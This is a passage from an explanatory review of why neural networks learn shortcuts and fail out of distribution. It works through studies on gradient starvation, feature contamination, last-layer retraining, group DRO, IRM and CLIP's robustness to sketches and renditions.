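At that point, the two groups pull in opposite directions on the spurious cue, but both support the core cue because it is right in both groups. The average pull in favour of the core cue is 2λ(1 − λ), which is 0.095 for a 5% minority but only 0.002 for a 0.1% minority. In an idealised calculation for a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the core cue grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)γ until it overtakes the shortcut. By this formula, overtaking takes about 20 times as long with the smaller minority.

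LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations give some support to this calculation. With a large enough minority, the weights on the third number rose and then fell, and several units learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. In further simulations with large minorities, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. They call this evidence preliminary because they have no proof for a full network with a fixed minority. The evidence does not contradict the theorem, which covers limited training with a minority that shrinks to zero.

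*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) varied the complexity and reliability of spurious cues in artificial data. According to LaBonte and Muthukumar's summary, networks learned core cues later when the spurious cues were easier, and they kept the spurious cue in separate groups of units even after learning the core one.

The networks that Shah and colleagues trained with a 95% reliable column did not make the same switch to the harder cue, possibly because their training set was finite. A network can memorise the exceptions in a finite set, which gives them positive margins and removes their influence on training before the network has learned the slabs. LaBonte and Muthukumar's networks trained on new examples at every step, so they could not memorise the exceptions.

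### Counting the bits in a rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, set aside the individual steps of training and compare the rules by how briefly each one lets someone describe the data. Suppose one person has to send the labels of N pictures to another who already has the pictures. The sender can first describe a rule for predicting the labels and then send whatever information the rule leaves out. A label to which the rule gives a probability p costs −log₂ p further bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot. Leaving out the bits that even a perfect rule would need,

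cost = bits for the rule + N × excess bits per label.

The sender describes the rule only once, but the second term grows with every label. A simple rule can therefore give the shortest total message for a small dataset, even if it predicts poorly.

Three hypothetical rules could label the bird pictures. The shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 excess bits per label. The robust rule, which uses the bird's shape, takes 1,100 bits to describe and needs 0.05 excess bits per label. A third rule takes 6,100 bits to describe and needs no excess bits, because it uses every cue in the picture, including signs of who took it and which backgrounds that photographer prefers.

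| Number of labels (N) | Shortcut | Robust rule | Rule using every cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,150 | 6,100 |
| 4,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 6,100 |
| 20,000 | 6,100 | 2,100 | 6,100 |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,100 | 6,100 |

The shortcut's total, 100 + 0.3N, equals the robust rule's, 1,100 + 0.05N, at N = 4,000. The robust rule's total equals the third rule's, 6,100, at N = 100,000. The robust rule has the lowest total only between those two sizes. With more than 100,000 pictures, the third rule has the lowest total, but it depends on the habits of particular photographers and may fail on pictures by someone new. So if training finds the rule with the lowest total, more data of the same kind first improves OOD accuracy and later reduces it.

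The range of N over which the robust rule needs the fewest total bits depends on how reliable the shortcut is. If the shortcut added only 0.06 excess bits per label, it would need fewer bits than the robust rule up to N = 100,000, where the third rule becomes the shortest, so the robust rule would never be the shortest. A perfect shortcut, with no excess bits, would be the shortest at every N. This agrees with what Shah and colleagues found when the simple column and the slabs predicted equally well.

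To test the theory, Marty and colleagues needed to measure how many bits it takes to encode a rule. They trained networks on larger and larger datasets in which only one cue was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples until the network had fully learned the cue. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

They then trained networks on their own version of Colored MNIST, in which the task was to say whether a digit was at least 5. In one setting, the digit always determined the label and the colour predicted it 75% of the time. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, and those trained on larger ones relied on the digit.

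In another setting, some labels were wrong, so the digit could predict the label with only 85% accuracy, and colour alone did not help predict it. Each image also had a pattern along one edge that showed which of two sources it came from, and the source and colour together determined the label exactly. To use this cue, a network had to memorise 50 patterns for each source. The networks relied on the digit most when the training set was of intermediate size, and relied on it less with larger sets as they learned the patterns.

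Across all the settings tested, the training-set sizes at which the theory predicted a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which the networks' main cue changed. As predicted, the first switch happened earlier when the colour cue was less reliable, and the second happened later when there were more patterns. However, the networks switched gradually, while in the theory they drop one cue entirely when they adopt another.

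The high correlation is good evidence that the balance between complexity and accuracy matters, at least for the small networks and neatly separated cues in these experiments. But Marty and colleagues measured complexity by training networks on each cue alone. The theory therefore uses how fast a network learns each cue to predict which one it will favour, and does not explain why colour is easier to learn than shape.

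### Failure without a misleading cue

Gradient starvation and the compression account both attribute out-of-distribution failures to cues that predicted the label in training. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that networks can also fail because of features that had no connection with the label.

In their mathematical model, core features determine the label completely, and background features vary independently of it. Ignoring the background would cost a network nothing. But a ReLU unit learns only from the examples that activate it, and during training each unit comes to respond mainly to one class. For a unit that responds to water birds, the push on its weight for a background feature z is proportional to

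E[z × 1(active) × (1(water bird) − 1(land bird))],

where E is the average over the training pictures and 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose z is the brightness of the picture, which averages 0.5 for both types of bird, and the two types are equally common. If the unit is active for every water bird and no land bird, the push is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A linear unit learns from both types, so the push is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The ReLU unit becomes sensitive to brightness even though brightness says nothing about the type of bird.

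Zhang and colleagues call this feature contamination. It does no harm while brightness stays within its usual range, but a large enough change in the background can push the unit's input below zero and switch the unit off, even though the bird's shape is still visible. They prove that a network with one hidden layer can reach almost no loss on in-distribution data and still have a high loss out of distribution, while a linear network does not pick up the background features. The proof uses a severe shift, in which every background feature changes from positive to negative at once. A contaminated network has not learned a shortcut in the usual sense, because the background did not predict the label in training.

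In their main experiment on real images, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained on captioned images that performs unusually well on OOD images. They trained new networks with the same architecture to reproduce CLIP's internal activations, then fitted linear probes to the activations of both and compared them on eight datasets. The new networks did about as well as CLIP in-distribution. But on OOD versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the robustness gap between ordinary networks and CLIP, and they did worse still on wildlife photographs and on a collection that mixes photographs with drawings.

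Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this gap, because any correlations in CLIP's activations should affect both networks about equally. This argument isn't conclusive, because a network could learn a shortcut for predicting the activations instead of the label. It could match CLIP's activations on the training images by using cues that happen to correlate with them there, and then fail to match them on other images.

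A more direct demonstration used CIFAR-10 images with a border of red pixels unrelated to the label. Visualisations of the trained network's features differed clearly in colour from those of a network trained on the original images, which suggests that it had learned features of the border. This supports the claim that contamination occurs in deeper networks but doesn't show how many of their OOD failures it causes.

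### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most direct test is to remove the correlation between a suspected cue and the label from the training data, then change the cue in the test. The failure should disappear if it occurred because the cue had predicted the label, and remain if feature contamination was responsible. The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues came close to this test, and its results with balanced training data suggest that the correlation was the main cause.

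The direction of a network's errors can also help distinguish shortcut learning from contamination. A network that follows a shortcut gives the answer associated with the cue, as the robot model π0 did when it reached for the bowl that matched the camera angle. Contamination weakens the network's response to the core cue, so there is no particular reason to expect its errors to match the background. In the same trials, SmolVLA failed without ever reaching for the wrong bowl, which would fit contamination but also any other difficulty with unfamiliar combinations.

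In artificial tasks, researchers can also replace the ReLU units with linear ones. Feature contamination should then disappear, but gradient starvation should remain, since it occurs even in a model that just adds up two cues.

Gradient starvation and the compression account are harder to tell apart because both could be true. Gradient starvation describes how training proceeds, while the compression account describes which rule training tends to reach. The logit penalty changed which cues networks used even though the data stayed the same. The compression account could still explain this result if the penalty made the harder cue easier to learn, because Marty and colleagues allow a rule's complexity to depend on the training method.

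A better test would keep the same training examples and vary only how long training lasts. If the number of examples determines which rule the network learns, extra passes through the same data should make little difference once it has settled on one. If the network is just learning the core cue slowly, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's idealised calculation, that cue could still overtake the shortcut later. Marty and colleagues' experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because they stopped training after three passes without sufficient improvement.

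## Features a network learns but does not use

A strong shortcut slows the learning of the core cue but does not always prevent it. A network that classifies birds by the background may therefore still have learned to recognise the birds themselves. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this by keeping a trained network's features and replacing only the layer that turns them into logits.

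### Replacing the last layer

Write h(x) for the list of features that a network's earlier layers compute from a picture x. The last layer gives each class k the logit

wₖ · h(x) + bₖ,

which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Kirichenko and colleagues first trained the whole network in the ordinary way on data with a spurious correlation. They then froze every layer except the last, discarded the old weights w and b, and fitted new ones on a small set in which every combination of label and spurious cue was equally common.

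Their main dataset, Waterbirds, consists of birds cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. In 240 of its 4,795 training pictures, the background does not match the bird. The researchers had about 500 balanced pictures for fitting the new layer, which had 2,048 input features, so they used a penalty that sets many weights to zero and averaged the results of ten fits. They did the same for hair colour in CelebA and for two collections of text.

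| Dataset | Spurious cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond or not) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (how two sentences relate) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

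The averages weight each group by its share of the training data. They fell because the new layer relied less on the spurious cue, which helps on most training examples.

### Why the recovered accuracy must come from the features

The frozen features h(x) must have distinguished water birds from land birds, because the retrained network reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy. If h(x) had contained information only about the background, then among pictures with water in them, the new layer would label the same fraction q of water birds and land birds as water birds. It would be right about a fraction q of the water birds and 1 − q of the land birds. One of those numbers is at most 50%, so no choice of weights could raise worst-group accuracy above 50%.

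The network could not have learned these features from the small balanced set alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on that set, worst-group accuracy was 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA.

But the features may have come from ImageNet rather than from the biased data. All the image networks in the table had first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. A new last layer on ImageNet features alone reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Without ImageNet, retraining the last layer raised that accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. CelebA is better evidence that ordinary training on biased data produces the core feature, because retraining the last layer of a network that started from random parameters raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

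Kirichenko and colleagues also removed the minority groups from the data used to train the features. Retraining the last layer still brought worst-group accuracy to 89.9% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA. Features learned from ImageNet explain most of the Waterbirds result. In CelebA, only the blond men were missing, so the network still had to learn hair colour to tell blond women from dark-haired ones.

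In another test, they kept the original last layer and replaced the background of the test pictures with plain grey. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds mixture had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% on those with grey backgrounds. For a network trained without any minority pictures, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The original last layer could therefore classify by the bird when the background gave no competing signal.

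On Waterbirds, the logit for a full picture is close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, so a network can use the bird's shape and still answer wrongly because the background outweighs it. If a duck adds 2 to the margin in favour of "water bird" and the forest behind it subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the answer is wrong. On a grey background, the same duck gives a margin of about 2 and the right answer.

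### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet classifiers

The same method had smaller effects on networks trained on ordinary photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer for nine broad classes to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When they fitted the layer on ordinary pictures, the network classified 92% of objects correctly on a black background but 86% on backgrounds from random other pictures. Fitting the layer on pictures with shuffled backgrounds improved accuracy on unusual backgrounds. The share of answers that matched the background's class instead of the object's fell from 14.8% to 11.2%.

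To test the preference for texture, they refitted only the last layer on ImageNet pictures repainted in other textures. This raised the share of shape choices on Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images from 21.4% to 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Refitting on repainted and ordinary pictures together gave 30.6% shape choices and 74.5% accuracy. A network trained from the start on repainted pictures chose the shape 81.4% of the time. So part of the preference for texture lies in the last layer's weights, but most of it seems to lie in the features.

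### When the core cue cannot be recovered

Retraining the last layer fails if the earlier layers never encoded the core cue. To find out when this happens, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from random parameters on the stacked pictures that Shah and colleagues had used, in which a simple digit sits above a harder image that determines the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer could classify by the lower image almost as well as a network trained on only the lower images.

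When the digit always matched the label, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group. Networks with a new last layer still reached high accuracy when the lower image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck. The core cue was hardest to recover when the shortcut was both perfectly predictive and much simpler.

Qiu and colleagues tracked what a network had learned by repeatedly fitting a new last layer during training. The network learned the core cue later when the spurious cue was more reliable or easier to learn. With unlimited new examples, it eventually learned the core cue even when the spurious cue was 99% reliable, but with a limited dataset the delay lowered final accuracy. Their simplified analysis suggests that units committed to the spurious cue stop learning about the core cue, so a small network might never learn it.

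Errors in the labels can also prevent recovery. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a two-layer linear network that predicts a number y from two cues. The core cue determines y up to an error with variance η²_core. In the training data the spurious cue follows y up to an error with variance η²_spu, but in the test it is pure noise. The training loss is lowest when the network gives the core cue the weight

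α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

and the spurious cue the weight 1 − α.

Suppose that the core cue's error variance is four times the spurious cue's, so that α = 0.2, and that the network has room for only one feature. That feature will be 0.2 × core + 0.8 × spurious. A new last layer can only rescale it. Multiplying by 5 restores the core cue to full strength but also adds four times the spurious cue, which is now noise. If the variances were swapped, α would be 0.8, and restoring the core cue would add only a quarter of the spurious cue.

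Ye and colleagues prove that when the core cue is less noisy than the spurious one, the error after retraining converges to at most (1 + η²_core/η²_spu) times the lowest possible error. When the core cue is noisier, the error can stay far above the minimum however long the network trains.

They tested this on Waterbirds by deliberately mislabeling some pictures. The background disagreed with the label in 5% of the training pictures throughout. With no wrong labels, a network trained on Waterbirds and then given a new last layer did 1.8 points better on the worst group than ImageNet features with no Waterbirds training. With 6% wrong labels, just above the 5% for the background, training on Waterbirds made the worst-group result worse, and with 10% it lowered the result by 5.5 points. On CelebA the benefit only shrank, from 2.5 points to 0.5.

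One remedy is to preserve some features selected without using the labels. This method freezes the main directions of variation in the ImageNet features and trains the rest of the network as usual. With 10% of the labels wrong, it reached 92.4% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds after last-layer retraining, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training.

### What a linear probe shows

The new last layer is a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the network's activations. Its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the original network's answers depended on it. Retraining the last layer of the CelebA network leaves the earlier activations unchanged, so a probe for hair colour on those activations would give the same result before and after retraining. But accuracy on the worst group rises from 46.9% to 88.3%.

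Finding a spurious cue, such as the background, in a network's activations is weak evidence that its answers depend on that cue. The networks that Qiu and colleagues trained often retained the spurious cue after learning the core one. When the spurious cue was highly reliable, the last layer also kept some weight on it, but when it was less reliable, the information about it faded.

A probe can even succeed on features that a network learned for another purpose. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, then fitted a new last layer on the stacked pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% for 7s versus 9s and 92.1% for coats versus dresses, although the original network had never trained on either pair. For cars versus trucks, it was only 61.4%.

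When the shortcut was perfect, a new layer added to a network trained on stacked digits separated 7s from 9s with about 99% accuracy. That is clearly above the control's 92.5%, so the network had learned something about the lower digit. For clothing, accuracy was no better than in the control. The new layer's success there doesn't show that the network had learned anything about coats and dresses, because features for 0s and 1s would have been enough.

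Showing that a network uses a cue requires changing the cue and checking whether the network's answer changes, as in the test with grey backgrounds. Even this can mislead if the replacement resembles one of the cue's values. Kirichenko and colleagues note that blacking out the upper digit may favour the answer that goes with a 1, since a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

### Training for the worst group

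Last-layer retraining corrects a network after ordinary training. Other methods change the training itself. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method of *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), replaces the average loss with the loss of the group that is doing worst:

minimise over f: max over g of R_g(f),

where R_g(f) is the average loss of network f on group g. Someone first assigns each training example to a group, such as "water bird on land". During training, the algorithm tracks the loss in each group, gives more weight to the groups with high losses, and updates the network on the reweighted examples.

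Group DRO can reverse the preference between two rules. In the collection of 1,000 bird pictures in which 95% of backgrounds match, a background rule with 95% confidence has a loss of about 0.05 on matching pictures and 3.0 on the others, for an average of 0.20. A shape rule that is right 90% of the time in every group, with 90% confidence, has a loss of about 0.33 in each. Ordinary training favours the background rule because its average loss is lower (0.20 against 0.33). Group DRO favours the shape rule because its loss on the worst group is lower (0.33 against 3.0).

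In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, about the same as last-layer retraining. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, notes that it can overfit small groups unless strongly regularised. A much simpler method uses the same labels to discard examples until all groups are the same size, then trains as usual. It reached 89.1% and 85.6%, respectively.

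### Training a second model on the first one's errors

*Just Train Twice* (2021) presents a method for training data without group labels. The method trains one model in the ordinary way, with some regularisation, then trains a second model with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong.

If the first model follows the background, its errors are the pictures with mismatched backgrounds. In the collection of 1,000 birds, counting each of the 50 errors 19 times would give them the same total weight as the 950 matching pictures, and the background would no longer predict the label. The method reached worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, but its settings were chosen on a validation set that had group labels.

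The method depends on the first model's errors overlapping with the minority group. Qiu and colleagues built data in which the spurious cue was not much easier to learn than the core cue, so the network learned both at the same time. The examples the first model got wrong then overlapped poorly with the minority group, and giving them extra weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

Wrong labels cause a different problem for Just Train Twice, which trains a second model to concentrate on the examples the first one got wrong. Those will include mislabelled examples that a good first model classified correctly. When Ye and colleagues mislabelled 10% of Waterbirds, features from Just Train Twice gave 78.6% accuracy on the worst group after last-layer retraining, nine points lower than features from ordinary training.

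### Looking for a cue that is equally reliable everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or nature reserves. It seeks features for which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment. In the definition that *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives, Φ computes the features, w turns them into an answer, and training should

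minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e,

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e.

Suppose the background matches the bird 99% of the time at one reserve and 91% at another, while shape identifies it correctly 90% of the time at both. The background is more accurate at each reserve, but the best margin for a background rule is log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 at the first and log(0.91/0.09) ≈ 2.3 at the second, so no single background rule is best at both. The best margin for a shape rule is about 2.2 at both. IRM therefore favors the shape rule, even though it is less accurate on the training data.

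The constraint is hard to impose directly. The practical version, as *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) presents it, adds a penalty to the loss:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(f) + α × (dRᵉ(t·f)/dt at t = 1)² ].

Here t multiplies all the logits and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if a slight change in the scale of the logits would not lower the loss in any environment. For a two-class rule with a constant margin m, confidence c and accuracy p, the derivative is m(c − p). Unless m = 0, which makes the rule useless, the penalty is zero only when the rule is calibrated in every environment. A shape rule with 90% confidence meets this condition at both reserves. A background rule with 95% confidence is underconfident at the first and overconfident at the second.

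Invariant risk minimization (IRM) assumes that some features have a stable relation to the label and that the training environments differ enough to reveal which features do not. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), IRM's main theoretical guarantee requires sufficiently diverse environments and covers only linear features and classifiers. Neural networks are not linear, so experiments are needed to test whether IRM helps them.

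### Plain training as a competitor

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared such methods under equal conditions. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven datasets, nine methods and three procedures for choosing the final model. Each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. In the usual protocol, which *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) also follows, researchers train a network on all the domains but one, choose the final model by accuracy on held-back data from the training domains, and test it on the remaining domain.

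Carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best methods on all the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose the final model, because in practice that choice cannot rely on the test domain.

The special methods sometimes achieve little. On Colored MNIST, where the test reverses the link between colour and label, *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that ordinary training scored 21.1%, IRM 21.5% and group DRO 21.2%, while the paper's new method scored 59.9%. Choosing a model by its accuracy in the training domains makes matters worse here, because colour predicts the labels in those domains better than the digit does.

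*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers one explanation for such results. Minimising the loss and a penalty together can leave the ordinary loss higher than necessary, which hurts accuracy on both familiar and new domains. Ye and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they retrained the last layer on the unseen domain of PACS, a collection of photographs and artwork, accuracy was 91.7% with features from ordinary training, 93.0% with group DRO and 72.4% with IRM. They used default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

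DomainBed tests methods on domains that are absent from training, while Waterbirds tests them on groups that are present but rare. Methods have more information to learn from in Waterbirds, especially if the groups are labelled. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much performance depends on those labels by removing them from both training and tuning, then measuring worst-group accuracy on several datasets, including a registry of heart patients (GRACE) and hospital records (MIMIC-IV).

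| Method, without group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | GRACE | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 93.3% | 72.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 67.2% | 72.1% |
| IRM | – | – | 89.9% | 64.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0% | 73.7% | – | – |

Just Train Twice lost most of its advantage on Waterbirds and did worse than ordinary training on CelebA and GRACE. Last-layer retraining still helped, but on CelebA it scored well below the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with balanced groups.

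Partial information gave mixed results. On chest X-rays, with labels for race but not for gender, group DRO scored 69.6% and IRM 71.4% on the worst combination of race and gender, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training. On GRACE, IRM fell to about half the accuracy of ordinary training. Gourabathina and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which corrects the logits using the examples a model handles worst. It came first on five of seven datasets in the test without group labels, but they acknowledge that it cannot recover information missing from the features.

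### When two cues always agree

No training method can identify the intended cue from the labels alone if another cue agrees with it on every training example. If Waterbirds lacked its 240 mismatched pictures, an engineer who wanted a bird classifier and one who wanted a background classifier would label every picture identically. Any training method would therefore give both engineers the same network, apart from random variation.

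When that network classifies a picture of a duck in a wood, its answer is right for one engineer and wrong for the other. Its accuracies on the two tasks therefore add up to 100% over a set of such mismatched pictures. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks for both tasks on data without mismatched pictures, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% for birds and 36.1% for backgrounds.

More pictures from the same source would not show which cue to use, because the cues would agree on those too. The special training methods would not help either. Group DRO would have no examples in the minority groups, a first model that followed the background would make no errors for Just Train Twice to emphasise, and both cues would be equally reliable in every environment IRM compared. The choice has to come from outside the original data, for example from a few labelled ducks in woods or an assumption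 about which cue will remain reliable. A network's bias towards simple rules is also such an assumption, but nobody chose it for the task.

In the full Waterbirds data, the 240 mismatched pictures show that the labels refer to the bird, since only the bird fits every label. A network that still relies on the background has failed to use this evidence. Wrong labels can make the data ambiguous again. If 10% of the labels are wrong about the bird and only 5% disagree with the background, the background predicts the training labels better than the bird does. Ye and colleagues conclude that without knowledge of the test conditions, nobody can tell which features will stay informative, and that other training methods that depend on the same labels are unlikely to solve the problem.

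Outside information can also be incomplete. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any division of the data into groups contains at least one group such that, if group DRO omits it, either ordinary training already does as well as possible on the worst of the remaining groups, or some solution that is optimal for those groups does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. An engineer who lists the backgrounds but overlooks the time of day may therefore improve accuracy on ducks in woods but reduce it on birds photographed at dusk.

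## Whether broader training data removes shortcuts

Another way to fight shortcuts is to collect more varied training data. If the training pictures show ducks in woods, on roofs and in cartoons, the background predicts the type of bird less well. But if a network then does better on unusual pictures, that may be because such pictures have become familiar, not because it has learned a better rule.

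### Accuracy on the line

To judge whether a model handles a shift unusually well, researchers need to compare it with ordinary models that have the same in-distribution accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on held-back data from the training source and on data from other sources. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models usually fell close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in nearly the same way as the original, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. Older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by the most similar training pictures, fell on the same lines as neural networks. Longer training, or more data from the same source, only moved a model along its line.

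The lines are straightest when both axes use the probit scale Φ⁻¹, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues derived such a line for a simple case in which each of two classes forms a round cloud of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

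Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy),

and the approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 80% accuracy in-distribution gets about 72% after the shift, and one with 95% gets about 88%.

The derivation requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. A test that rearranges backgrounds violates this condition, because it changes a cue that some models use and others don't. In the bird example, the background rule is more accurate than the shape rule in-distribution but less accurate on the balanced set.

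The relation also fails on some real data. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% on slides from a new hospital. On small photographs with random noise added to each pixel, a linear fit explained only 44% of the variation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. Spurious features can contribute to this reversal by displacing the core ones.

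Where the line does hold, a model's height above it is called its effective robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, write it as

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)),

where β gives the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from in-distribution accuracy. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, so a model with 75% on ImageNet should get about 63%. If it gets 69% instead, its effective robustness is 6 points. A model that improves on both tests but stays on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

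### The case for scale

The best evidence that broad training helps came from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web. CLIP learns to match images to captions, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a duck", without training on ImageNet's labels.

CLIP models lost only about 6 points on ImageNet-V2, half the usual drop. Their advantage on drawings was much larger. One version scored 63.4% on ImageNet photographs and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches of the same classes. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that an ImageNet-trained model that scores 68% on the photographs would get only about 14% on the sketches. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023)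 reports that other models trained on images and text are also robust.

Networks' preferences between shape and texture have also changed. The networks in the 2018 cue-conflict experiment mostly classified images by texture, while the top-performing networks in the 2026 test with computer-modelled objects favoured shape slightly. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different images. The 2026 study by Kato, He and colleagues also showed that networks trained on images and text can have a stronger preference for shape without using it as people do.

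### What made CLIP robust

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their variety, captions in training, phrases at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards the network for matching each image to its own caption and not to others.

To test whether captions made OpenAI's CLIP robust, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network to match the pictures to this text and another to predict the usual class labels from the same pictures. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the two networks were about equally accurate on test sets from other distributions, and both were far less accurate there than CLIP, so captions alone did not produce its robustness.

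They then did the reverse, keeping the varied images but removing most of the language. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr pictures without any text, then taught it ImageNet's classes using the 11% of pictures whose captions contained exactly one class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under the shifts, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

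Varying the phrases or using a contrastive loss on ImageNet did not help either. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images as the explanation, since models trained on random subsets stay on the same line. The remaining explanation was the variety of the training images. This conclusion is less certain for strong models, because the models in these comparisons were far less accurate than OpenAI's.

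Fang and colleagues' experiments separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training method, but they don't show why varied data helps. It might lead a network to learn features that work on any kind of picture, or it might only contain the kinds of picture used in the tests. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch are OOD for a network trained on it, but they may not be for a network trained on pictures from the whole web.

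### Training without the test's own style

Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched for near-duplicates of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. About 3.1% of the sketches had near-duplicates there, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of sketches with close counterparts in LAION-400M, but only about 35% of those without.

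This correlation might arise because common objects are both easier to recognise and more often drawn, so the researchers also changed the training data. For each test sketch, they removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than its closest match in the ImageNet training set. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2% but still about 30 points above the ImageNet line. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

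The remaining pictures still included many drawings. A network trained on photographs of dogs and drawings of other animals has seen both the object and the style, even if it has never seen a drawing of a dog. A follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), therefore removed the whole style. The researchers hand-labelled 19,000 web images, mainly by texture. Pictures with fine surface detail counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified surfaces, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, counted as renditions. They then used classifiers trained on these labels to extract about 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from LAION. They also removed misplaced pictures from the standard tests.

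They then trained CLIP models on collections of equal size and measured average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training images (about 57 million in each case) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million natural images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

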